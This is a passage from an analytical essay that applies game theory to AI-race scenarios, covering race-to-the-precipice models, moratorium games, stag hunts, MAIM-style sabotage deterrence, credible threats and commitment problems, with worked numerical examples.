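The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster for two teams:

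| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

### Why rivals, enmity and knowledge add risk

More enmity always raises the risk in this model, because winning becomes more valuable while an extra precaution sets a team back by the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Such preferences may exist in practice. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote a warning that officials might follow the logic of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

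More teams usually raise the risk too. When nobody knows any capability, going from two teams to five (with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1) raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent, because each team now expects to lose and so gives up less by being careless. When all capabilities are public, extra teams shrink the typical gap between the best team and the second best, which is the gap that lets the leader be careful. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At *µ* = 10, five teams are safer than two (a risk of 0.5 per cent against 1.3 per cent), because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

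Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more or less dangerous. At *µ* = 2, a team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting a corner will decide the race, and the risk isn't worth taking. If the same teams learn that they are nearly equal, a small cut does decide the race, so they keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. But with *e* = 0.5, as the last row of the table shows, teams that know both their own and each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, since many of them learn that the gap is too large to be worth closing. Armstrong and colleagues' abstract is therefore too sweeping in concluding that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, as they acknowledge later in the paper.

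The assumption that the higher score always wins also exaggerates the value of a small cut. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the same model. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is what they call decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 6 a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and as *m* grows without limit the higher score always wins, as in the original model. They also work out the follower's level of safety in that limit, which Armstrong and colleagues don't give. It is 1 − *e* times the leader's, just low enough that the leader can't afford to relax.

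Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the main example (*µ* = 1.44 and enmity 0.9), public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6, and safer below that. Luck matters more at lower decisiveness, so two states that know they are close gain little from cutting corners, and both quickly become more careful. In the model, the race is also more dangerous if the loser's own tests can cause a disaster, because a state's precautions then do less to protect it.

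Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two historical cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the United States, which did not know the real numbers and thought it was far behind, rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public, and they argue that it set off a space race because it showed that the two programmes were close. These cases are weak evidence for the model, since the researchers chose them as illustrations and the danger of a missile build-up comes more from the size of the arsenals than from faulty testing. They are still a good reason to ask what each actor in a scenario believes about the size of its lead. If a scenario has two companies that are nearly level, know it, and are both fully careful, its writer has to explain why neither takes less care to get ahead.

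### A leader and a laggard

The moratorium game in the preprint by Roussel and colleagues has almost the same structure, except that each state chooses between only two levels of safety. A state that pauses has *s* = 1 and a state that races has *s* = 0.85, which reflects their 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. One state, the leader, has a capability advantage of Δ over the other, the laggard.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

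*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)),

where *σ* measures how much luck matters and equals 1/*m* in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Racing gives a state a boost of *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A leader that races against a pausing laggard wins with probability *P*/(*P* + (1 − *P*)exp(−*B*)), and one that pauses against a racing laggard wins with probability *P*/(*P* + (1 − *P*)exp(*B*)). At equal capability and *σ* = 0.1, a state has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both do the same, 82 per cent if it races alone and 18 per cent if it pauses alone.

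A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. (*W* is the winner's advantage, on a scale from 0 to 1, and not the *W* of the build-or-pause game.) If state *i* has safety *sᵢ* and its rival has *sⱼ*, the average payoff to *i* is

P(*i* wins) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*].

The Nash check asks two things of each state: whether it would pause if the other pauses, and whether it would pause even if the other races. That makes four thresholds for *C*, with *s* = 0.85 for racing:

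| A state pauses when *C* is at least | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| if the other pauses | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | the same, with *P* in place of 1 − *P* |
| if the other races | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | the same, with *P* in place of 1 − *P* |

At equal capability, both states have the same thresholds, which are easy to check by hand. Let *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If both pause, each gets 0.5. A state that breaks the pause wins 82 per cent of the time and gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.59. If the rival races, a state gets 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing and 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C* by pausing, so pausing is better only when *C* is above about 8.86. Joint racing is therefore the only equilibrium below 1.59, joint racing and joint pausing are both equilibria between 1.59 and 8.86, and joint pausing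 is the only equilibrium above 8.86.

More luck makes a pause easier, because a player gains less by racing. With *σ* = 0.2, the two bounds fall to about 0.76 and 2.16. A smaller prize has a similar effect. With *W* = 0.7 and *σ* = 0.1, the bounds are about 0.81 and 5.91.

Roussel and colleagues call the possible results four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, in Safe Harmony both pause, and in Trust the two states are in a stag hunt. The fourth world, Subversion, needs a gap in capability. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because this is its only real chance. Putting different leads into the thresholds, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, gives these ranges for *C*:

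| Leader's advantage | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

When the lead is 0.2, a laggard that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. A scenario in which the leading state stops first and the laggard follows would fail the check over much of this range.

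### What "pause" means here

The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, even when both pause, so one of them builds superintelligence in every outcome. Pausing in this model means developing slowly with perfect safety, whereas in the pause story it means that nobody builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas *σ* only affects which state builds it.

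Suppose we change the game so that a joint pause leaves both states where they are, which is worth 0.5 to each (halfway between winning and losing safely), and a state that builds while the other pauses is certain to finish first. Breaking the pause now yields 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so a joint pause is an equilibrium only when *C* is above about 2.33, compared with 1.59 in the original game. If the rival races, a state that pauses no longer has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is. Safe Harmony therefore disappears, and the game is a stag hunt whenever *C* is above 2.33. A scenario writer arguing for a true moratorium can cite this model for the claim that a joint pause may be stable, but not for the claim that fear of catastrophe alone would make states stop.

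The restriction to two options also matters. Adding *C* to every payoff and dividing by 1 + *C* does not change which gambles a state would accept, and it gives the payoffs used by Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*). The model is therefore a special case of the public-capabilities model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who prove that their game has only one equilibrium in fixed choices when states can choose any level of safety.

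The stag hunt here comes from allowing only two safety levels. At *C* = 2, a state that breaks a joint pause by racing gets 0.45 instead of 0.50, so the pause seems stable. But a state that lowers its safety only to 0.95 gets 0.53. If states can choose any level, they undercut each other until both are at 0.6, with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. At *C* = 5, joint racing unravels instead, because a racing state would gain slightly by raising its safety from 0.85 to 0.90, and both states end up taking full precautions. The boundary between the two cases is at *C* = 4.

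Roussel and colleagues defend the two options as closer to how governments decide. They list a third as a possible extension but expect it to be rational only in very specific circumstances. Two options seem reasonable for a treaty that bans large training runs outright, but they are too few for a scenario in which companies promise to be responsible, because small breaches are the most tempting kind.

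### The argument for a stag hunt

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes, mostly without formulas, that states face a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. The paper argues that a superintelligence able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, and even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people at home enough power to override democratic checks. A state that believed its rival was holding back would therefore prefer to hold back too.

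The argument works against people who think the prize is enormous and the danger negligible, but it does not establish the ranking by itself. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they write as if any non-negligible probability of disaster were enough. In the build-or-pause game, the risk has to exceed a threshold that depends on how much a state wants to win. Their best reply is probably that they assume states mainly want to survive, in which case winning is worth little more than being left alone, and the threshold is low.

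The paper's payoff table has an error. Read with the row player's payoff first, as is usual, it gives a state 10 for joint cooperation, 2 for cooperating alone, 0 for defecting alone and 1 for joint defection. Cooperation would then be dominant, and the states wouldn't need to trust each other. Swapping the 2 and the 0 gives the stag hunt described in the text.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification could be far from perfect, because the necessary confidence in the rival falls as the gap between joint cooperation and joint defection widens. In terms of the four payoffs *R*, *T*, *S* and *P* from the small games (reward, temptation, sucker's payoff and punishment), a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above

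(*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

The necessary confidence depends on how much a state loses by defecting against a cooperator, compared with how much it loses by cooperating against a defector, and not on the gap between *R* and *P*. With the corrected table it is only 1/9, or 11 per cent. But in the build-or-pause game with a 20 per cent risk, making defeat five times as bad raised the necessary confidence from 44 to 71 per cent, even though it widened the gap between a joint pause and a joint race from 18 to 34.

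In one of their own examples, the United States needs even more confidence that China will hold back. It could build superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. They conclude that the United States would build. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. States that fear defeat as much as extinction may well be in a stag hunt, but they would need very good verification to hold back.

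### When the check permits two stories

A joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria of a stag hunt, so a story with either outcome passes the check. Game theorists have two standard ways of choosing between such equilibria, besides looking for a focal point.

One equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if every player prefers it to the other. In a stag hunt this is always the joint pause. The argument for expecting it is that two states that can talk should be able to agree on the outcome they both want, but their talk may reveal little about what they intend. With Myerson's numbers, a state that intends to race gets 40 if its rival pauses and 20 if its rival races, so it has good reason to promise a pause, just as a state that intends to pause does.

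*Risk dominance* identifies the safer choice for a state that is unsure what its rival will do. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better against a rival equally likely to choose either option. Pausing is risk-dominant if the confidence a state needs that its rival will pause, before pausing itself, is below 50 per cent, and racing is risk-dominant if it is above.

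| Game | Confidence needed to pause | Risk-dominant outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Myerson's stag hunt | 67% | race |
| Build-or-pause, 20% risk | 44% | pause |
| The same, with defeat five times as bad | 71% | race |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal capability, *σ* = 0.1, *C* = 2 | 79% | race |
| The same, *C* = 5 | 20% | pause |
| Katzke and Futerman, corrected table | 11% | pause |

In Roussel and colleagues' model at equal capability, the switch comes at a *C* of about 2.92 when *σ* is 0.1 and about 1.21 when *σ* is 0.2. When *σ* is 0.1 and *C* is between 1.59 and 2.92, a joint pause is an equilibrium that both states prefer, but a state with no information about its rival would not risk pausing.

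Actors need not follow either criterion. Risk dominance is most useful when the actors know nothing about each other, but states usually know something. In the pause story, a clean inspection report leaves A 89 per cent confident in B, which is enough for every row of the table. The writer can therefore justify the pause at a 20 per cent risk of losing control, but this depends on A's initial estimate that B was only 20 per cent likely to cheat. If A's initial estimate had been 80 per cent, the same report would leave it only a third confident in B, and A would race.

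Two recent models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh suggest that the problem remains even when actors can watch each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed of development while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the danger of getting ahead of safety is low, racing is the only equilibrium in strategies that depend on the current state of the race. When the danger is high, a restrained strategy called pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria. The firms can choose any speed, so two equilibria can arise even when actors have more than two options.

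In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) vary how much each firm trusts its rival not to be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make things worse, because a firm may prefer to wait for that proof before it stops.

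If the outcome depends on what each state believes the other will do, then stories about the race can affect it. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not clearly appear to be racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing a race. In a prisoner's dilemma this would make no difference, because both sides would race anyway. In a stag hunt, a widely read scenario could raise each state's confidence that the other will pause by predicting a pause, or lower it below what the state needs to pause by predicting a race.

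## Testing threats by working backwards

In the pause story, each state keeps the treaty because it believes the other would sabotage a cheater. That belief is reasonable only if a state that caught its rival cheating would want to go through with the sabotage, and the story doesn't cover that situation.

The standard way to test a threat is *backward induction*. The analyst starts with the last decisions in the game tree, where every option leads straight to an ending, and works out what the actor at each one would choose. The analyst then replaces each of these decisions with the payoffs of the chosen option, because the other actors can foresee that choice. The decisions one step earlier are now the last ones, so the analyst repeats the process until it reaches the first decision.

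A *subgame* is the part of a game that remains from a given point onward. Strategies that are in equilibrium in every subgame, including those the scenario never reaches, form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this standard in 1965.

### The sabotage game

Take the pause story at a 5 per cent risk of losing control. B moves first and either complies or cheats. If it cheats, A finds out and either stands by or sabotages the project. Standing by leads to the payoffs of the build-or-pause game, 5 for B and −14 for A. Suppose that sabotage is worth −8 to B, which loses its project and ends up in a crisis, and −6 to A. (This version leaves out A's option to race in reply.)

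| What happens | B's payoff | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B complies | 0 | 0 |
| B cheats, A stands by | 5 | −14 |
| B cheats, A sabotages | −8 | −6 |

A decides last. Once B has cheated, A prefers a payoff of −6 to one of −14, so it sabotages, which makes its threat credible. B can foresee this, so it is choosing between 0 for complying and −8 for cheating. It therefore complies, and the pause holds.

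Now suppose sabotage would escalate into a wider conflict and leave A with −20 instead of −6. A would then prefer to stand by after B cheats, so B expects to get 5 by cheating and does so.

A Nash check misses this. Here is the second version as a payoff table, with B's payoff first:

| | A would sabotage a cheater | A would stand by |
|---|---|---|
| B complies | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B cheats | −8, −20 | 5, −14 |

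The top left cell is a Nash equilibrium. B would lose 8 by cheating, and A gains nothing by dropping its threat, because the threat doesn't affect A's payoff as long as B complies. The bottom right cell is also a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one of the two that is subgame-perfect. A scenario writer who runs only the Nash check would conclude that the pause holds in both versions.

The threat is credible whenever sabotage leaves A with more than −14. The harm to B doesn't affect this, so A can't make an empty threat credible just by threatening greater harm.

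### Missed projects and false alarms

So far we have assumed that A always finds out. If A instead detects a secret project in time with probability *d*, and then sabotages it, B's average payoff from cheating is −8*d* + 5(1 − *d*), or 5 − 13*d*. This is below 0 when *d* is above 5/13, or about 38 per cent. The inspectors in the pause story find half of all secret projects, which is enough if sabotage always works. If it can fail, and B still gets 5 when it does, sabotage has to work at least 77 per cent of the time to keep B's average payoff below 0.

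A might also attack B even if B has kept the treaty. Suppose this happens with probability *f* and lowers B's payoff by 8, as before. Complying is then worth −8*f*, while cheating is worth −1.5 if the chance of detection is 50 per cent and sabotage is reliable. B therefore does better by cheating if *f* is above about 19 per cent.

After a clean report, A still thinks there is an 11 per cent chance that B has a hidden project, but that suspicion alone does not make it attack. A's expected loss from standing by is 14 × 0.11, or about 1.6, while it loses 6 from sabotage whether B is guilty or not. If A fears defeat five times as much, so that its payoff from defeat is −50, the expected loss from standing by rises to about 5.8. With that much fear, A would attack after a clean report if it had initially thought B was 21 per cent likely to cheat, instead of 20, so the fear that makes A's threat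 credible could also lead it to attack a B that had complied.

Strictly speaking, no subgame begins after a clean report, because A doesn't know which position it is in. Game theorists handle this with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each actor holds a belief about its position, updates that belief from what it sees, and chooses its best option given the belief. The 20 per cent has to represent A's doubts about what B wants, since a B known to have the payoffs above would never cheat.

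### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal built on this kind of threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a regime in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that states will behave this way by default and should try to make the arrangement more stable. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center, published a reply to critics in September 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats a "Threat of Sabotage" regime as a possible default, but with considerable uncertainty about how stable it would be.

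MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after being attacked. Working backwards shows that a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by retaliating, so its threat can look empty. Sabotage, by contrast, comes before the rival has finished building, and in the first version of the game A is better off carrying it out. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) makes a similar distinction, describing MAIM as preemption that doesn't depend on retaliation. The sabotage would have to come early. In the race modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the winner dominates everyone else completely, so the loser has no second strike to deter it.

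MAIM doesn't need a treaty in its simplest form, but the tree is the same as in the pause story, with "builds superintelligence" in place of "cheats". Deterrence needs four things, and each corresponds to a number in the game:

| What deterrence needs | Where it appears in the game |
|---|---|
| A red line that A can see B cross | *d*, which has to be above 38 per cent |
| The ability to stop the project | B's payoff after sabotage, here −8 |
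| The will to act | A's payoff after sabotage, which has to be above −14 |
| Assurance for a state that complies | *f*, which has to be below 19 per cent if *d* is 50 per cent |

### Can a rival see the line?

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis objects that a state which waits for this has waited almost until the end. AI also speeds up research gradually, so a rival can approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. He also finds the proposal circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but a state that needs inspections to tell when the line has been crossed can't credibly threaten to respond.

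AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents allow.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals plenty of time. If that proves too optimistic, inspections could support an earlier red line. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could meet a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

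They are right about precision, at least in this game. B only has to believe that A is more than 38 per cent likely to notice and act in time, and a vague red line may be enough to convince it. Speed is the harder problem, because the argument for MAIM needs a recursion fast enough to give one state an overwhelming lead but slow enough for its rivals to interrupt. Delaney notes this trade-off in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and thinks a recursion lasting months to years probably satisfies both conditions. A scenario in which the recursion takes three weeks can't rely on MAIM to prevent it, unless the red line comes much earlier. Abecassis would put the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, and accept that this delays some of AI's benefits.

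### Can sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project without ending it. In tabletop exercises he has seen, where people play governments and companies, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. He acknowledges that the sample is limited, but he had not yet seen a scenario in which attacks halted AI development, even when they were unrestricted.

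In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the political scientists Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise an objection that applies even if sabotage always works. A state that gives up its project to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would from the attack itself, so it may as well continue. In the sabotage game, this means that B's payoff after sabotage is close to 0, not −8. If B loses only the money it spent, worth perhaps 1, it does better by cheating unless the chance of detection is above 83 per cent. If it loses nothing, it does better by cheating unless detection is certain.

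To bring B's payoff back down to −8, A has to threaten more than the project. Abecassis calls this a move from deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the actor regret it even if it succeeds. Punishment risks a wider war, so it also lowers A's own payoff from acting. The −8 and the −6 in the table are therefore connected, and a coder who makes the sabotage harsher for B should usually lower A's payoff too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a similar problem could develop over time if states learn to protect their projects against quieter forms of interference, leaving only the threat of missile attack.

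Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it refused to negotiate and ignored milder responses, its rivals would at least know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would keep racing despite such a response, partly because AI development currently depends on large data centres and fragile supply chains that are hard to protect.

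Slowing a rival is a weaker result than deterring it, though, and a scenario writer has to choose between them. The tabletop exercises support a story in which sabotage slows both sides. A story in which neither side builds requires sabotage that would leave B clearly worse off than if it had never tried to build.

### Would a rival really act?

In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the threat is credible, because the target can threaten to retaliate. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

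B's response to sabotage adds a third move to the tree. B can accept the loss, which leaves B with −8 and A with −6, or retaliate, which leaves A with −20. If retaliating would leave B with −12, B accepts, so A can safely sabotage and B never cheats. But if B's leaders would lose power by accepting the attack, and retaliating is worth −7 to them, B would retaliate, so A stands by and B cheats. A small change in how B's leaders value retaliating can therefore decide whether the pause holds.

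Wildeford and Delaney add that governments may not recognise the danger in time. Training a large AI model is seen as legitimate today while bombing a data centre is not, and a state would have to be very sure of what superintelligence means before reversing those views. They also doubt that either country would get far enough ahead to dominate, since China was only about six months behind in 2025.

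Hendrycks and Khoja answer most of this. They argue that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, so they don't need to be convinced about superintelligence first. Attitudes also change with strategic realities, and mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd to many people in 1930. Once officials understand what is at stake, they will regard sabotage as self-defence. But these are mainly reasons for A to act, and Hendrycks and Khoja say much less about what B would do afterwards, on which the outcome of the three-move game depends.

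Delaney later estimated the probabilities in this argument for a case where the United States is ahead and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China acts and delays American AI by at least six months. If that also happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen.

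He notes that the third premise affects the second, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. The premises also affect whether the United States races at all. If the United States knew that China would attack and that it would back down in response, it would not race openly, and China would have nothing to attack. The 25 per cent is a reasonable guess about whether such pressure slows AI, but if MAIM worked perfectly, we would see neither an open race nor an attack.

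### Would a state that complies be safe?

Rehman and his colleagues worry most about mistakes. Nobody will know exactly when a rival's project becomes dangerous, so they expect each side to watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and they foresee "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates these objections and adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. And if one side reaches superintelligence before it is attacked, it can prevent the attack.

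In the game, this is the problem of false alarms. Better detection solves it only if the evidence also shows when B is complying. If A sabotages at the slightest doubt, it catches nearly every secret project but still fails to deter B, because it attacks a compliant B so often that B gains nothing by complying.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to hasty attacks, but they argue that these dangers come from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. (Fear of a coming shift in power can make a state attack first, and needs a separate test.) They propose to reduce the dangers through inspections, talks about where the red lines are, and responses that start mild and escalate. Their argument is a fair answer to anyone who expects calm without MAIM. It is less convincing to someone who thinks an official policy of sabotage would itself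 make governments quicker to attack, and a two-player game with fixed payoffs can't settle that disagreement.

Mazarr would remove the threat. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one side can seize control. The United States and China could then promise not to attack each other's projects, while each makes its own society and AI infrastructure harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. It presents its strategy as a way to avoid disaster on the path to AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down.

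MAIM increases what B loses if A catches it, while resilience reduces what B gains if it succeeds. If that gain is small enough, B has no reason to build while A pauses, as in the build-or-pause game, and the pause needs no threat. But the two strategies can conflict. Mazarr wants states to protect and disperse their AI infrastructure, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence by sabotage needs projects to stay vulnerable. And if resilience makes defeat less bad for A without making victory much less valuable to B, A may lose its reason to sabotage while B still has a reason to build.

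### When both sides sabotage anyway

This assumes that A sabotages only if B builds. In Root's model, which RAND published in June 2026, mutual sabotage comes from a prisoner's dilemma played once. Holding back can't spare a state from sabotage in that game, because the state has no way to show its restraint before its rival decides.

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, since game theorists often use it to explain cooperation. The last extension adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems, which could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

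Root's first result is a problem for a story in which two states hold back out of fear of each other but can't tell whether the other is holding back. It doesn't refute the pause story, in which inspectors visit before anyone decides about sabotage.

### Making an empty threat credible

In the version with escalation, A gets −14 by standing by and −20 by acting. Carrying out its threat would leave A 6 worse off, so the threat isn't credible. Strategists since Schelling have looked for ways to make such threats credible, and a scenario can use any of them as long as it appears in the game tree.

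A can delegate the decision by giving a commander binding orders to act on any proven violation. If B knows that A can't withdraw the orders in time, A's reluctance no longer matters. However, the commander will also act on false alarms. Without delegation, A loses 14 when B cheats, whereas with it A loses 20 only when the alarm is false, so A gains from delegating as long as the chance of a false alarm is below 70 per cent. But with detection at 50 per cent, B complies only if the chance of a false alarm is below 19 per cent.

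B can bind itself too. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks its AI projects. If B has made a believable commitment of this kind before A delegates anything, delegating would bind A to starting a war. Much then depends on who commits first and whether the other side finds out, so the writer has to include both facts.

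A tripwire makes standing by worse for the side that made the threat. During the Cold War, the United States kept troops in West Berlin who could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but whose deaths would have made it very hard for an American president to do nothing. In the pause story, A might station its own staff in B's data centres, so that B would have to detain or expel them before it could build. For the tripwire to work, A's payoff from standing by has to fall by at least 6, and the expulsion of its staff may not lower it that much.

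Reputation works in a similar way if A expects more challenges. Acting now lowers A's payoff by 6 compared with standing by, and each further challenge of the same size would lower it by 14. Acting is therefore worthwhile if standing by would make another such challenge at least 43 percentage points more likely. But superintelligence may be the last challenge, because a state that lets its rival win might never be able to act again. Selten showed in 1978 that when the number of challenges is known, backward induction can make even a long series of threats lose credibility. The last threat is empty, so carrying out the one before it protects nothing, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Reputation can matter again if challengers are unsure whether A would prefer to fight. Past behaviour can also make threats less credible, and Delaney mentions that China has issued many "final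 warnings" that came to little.

Schelling's best-known answer was a threat that leaves something to chance. A state that would never choose a disastrous conflict may still be willing to take a step that carries some risk of one. Suppose A can respond to cheating with limited steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of setting off the conflict that leaves B with −8 and A with −20. After each step, B can stop, which returns both to 0, or keep building. If B expects A to continue, it stops after the first step, because going on only adds risk. A's average payoff from taking that first step is therefore −2, compared with −14 for standing by, so A takes it. B can foresee this, so it complies from the start.

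This is similar to the ladder of responses in MAIM, and it needs only a small risk at each step. But the same tree has a second subgame-perfect equilibrium. If B expects A to give up, B keeps building after any step. Taking the first step would then give A −14.6 on average, which is worse than standing by, so A never takes it and B cheats. The pause holds only if B has some reason to expect A to keep taking steps, such as A's conduct in an earlier crisis.

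## Testing promises when the balance of power will shift

Many AI scenarios end with one state far ahead of all the others and treating them well. In the pause story, for example, the two states might agree to lift the pause after several years, and A might then build a superintelligence that it can control, share the benefits, and leave B's government alone. The writer has to explain why B wouldn't attack earlier, when it could see that A was going to win and still had the means to attack.

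Promises can be empty in the same way as threats. A may sincerely promise today to treat B well, but it would have to keep the promise when B can no longer enforce it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides, but one side will later gain by breaking it and the other knows this.

### Why a state might attack while it still can

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. They may have private information, for example about their military strength, and a reason to bluff about it. Or they may both see a good settlement but be unable to rely on each other to keep it. Fearon attributes preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, to this inability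 to make binding promises. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even when both states know everything about each other.

For example, suppose two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in each period, which could stand for wealth or influence. There are two periods, now and later. Later counts four times as much as now, so a fixed share of the prize in both periods is worth five times that share. If the states fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize per period because of the war. B would win a war today with probability 0.5, but only with probability 0.1 after A's breakthrough.

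We can work backwards from the later period, when war would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to B. B would then have to accept any division, so A has no reason to offer it anything. War now is worth (0.5 − 0.1) × 5 = 2.0 to B. Even if A gives B the whole prize today, peace is worth only 1 + 4 × 0 = 1.0 to B, so B attacks.

| | Worth to B | Worth to A |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Peace, with everything for B now and nothing later | 1.0 | 4.0 |
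| A binding promise of 0.45 for B in each period | 2.25 | 2.75 |

Both states prefer the binding promise to war. But after the breakthrough, A could keep the whole prize instead of 0.55 of it, which is worth an extra 4 × 0.45 = 1.8. If nothing binds A, B should expect it to keep the whole prize. Even if B bargained hard, it could get at most 0.2 per period after the breakthrough, because A could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting. Peace would then be worth at most 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 to B.

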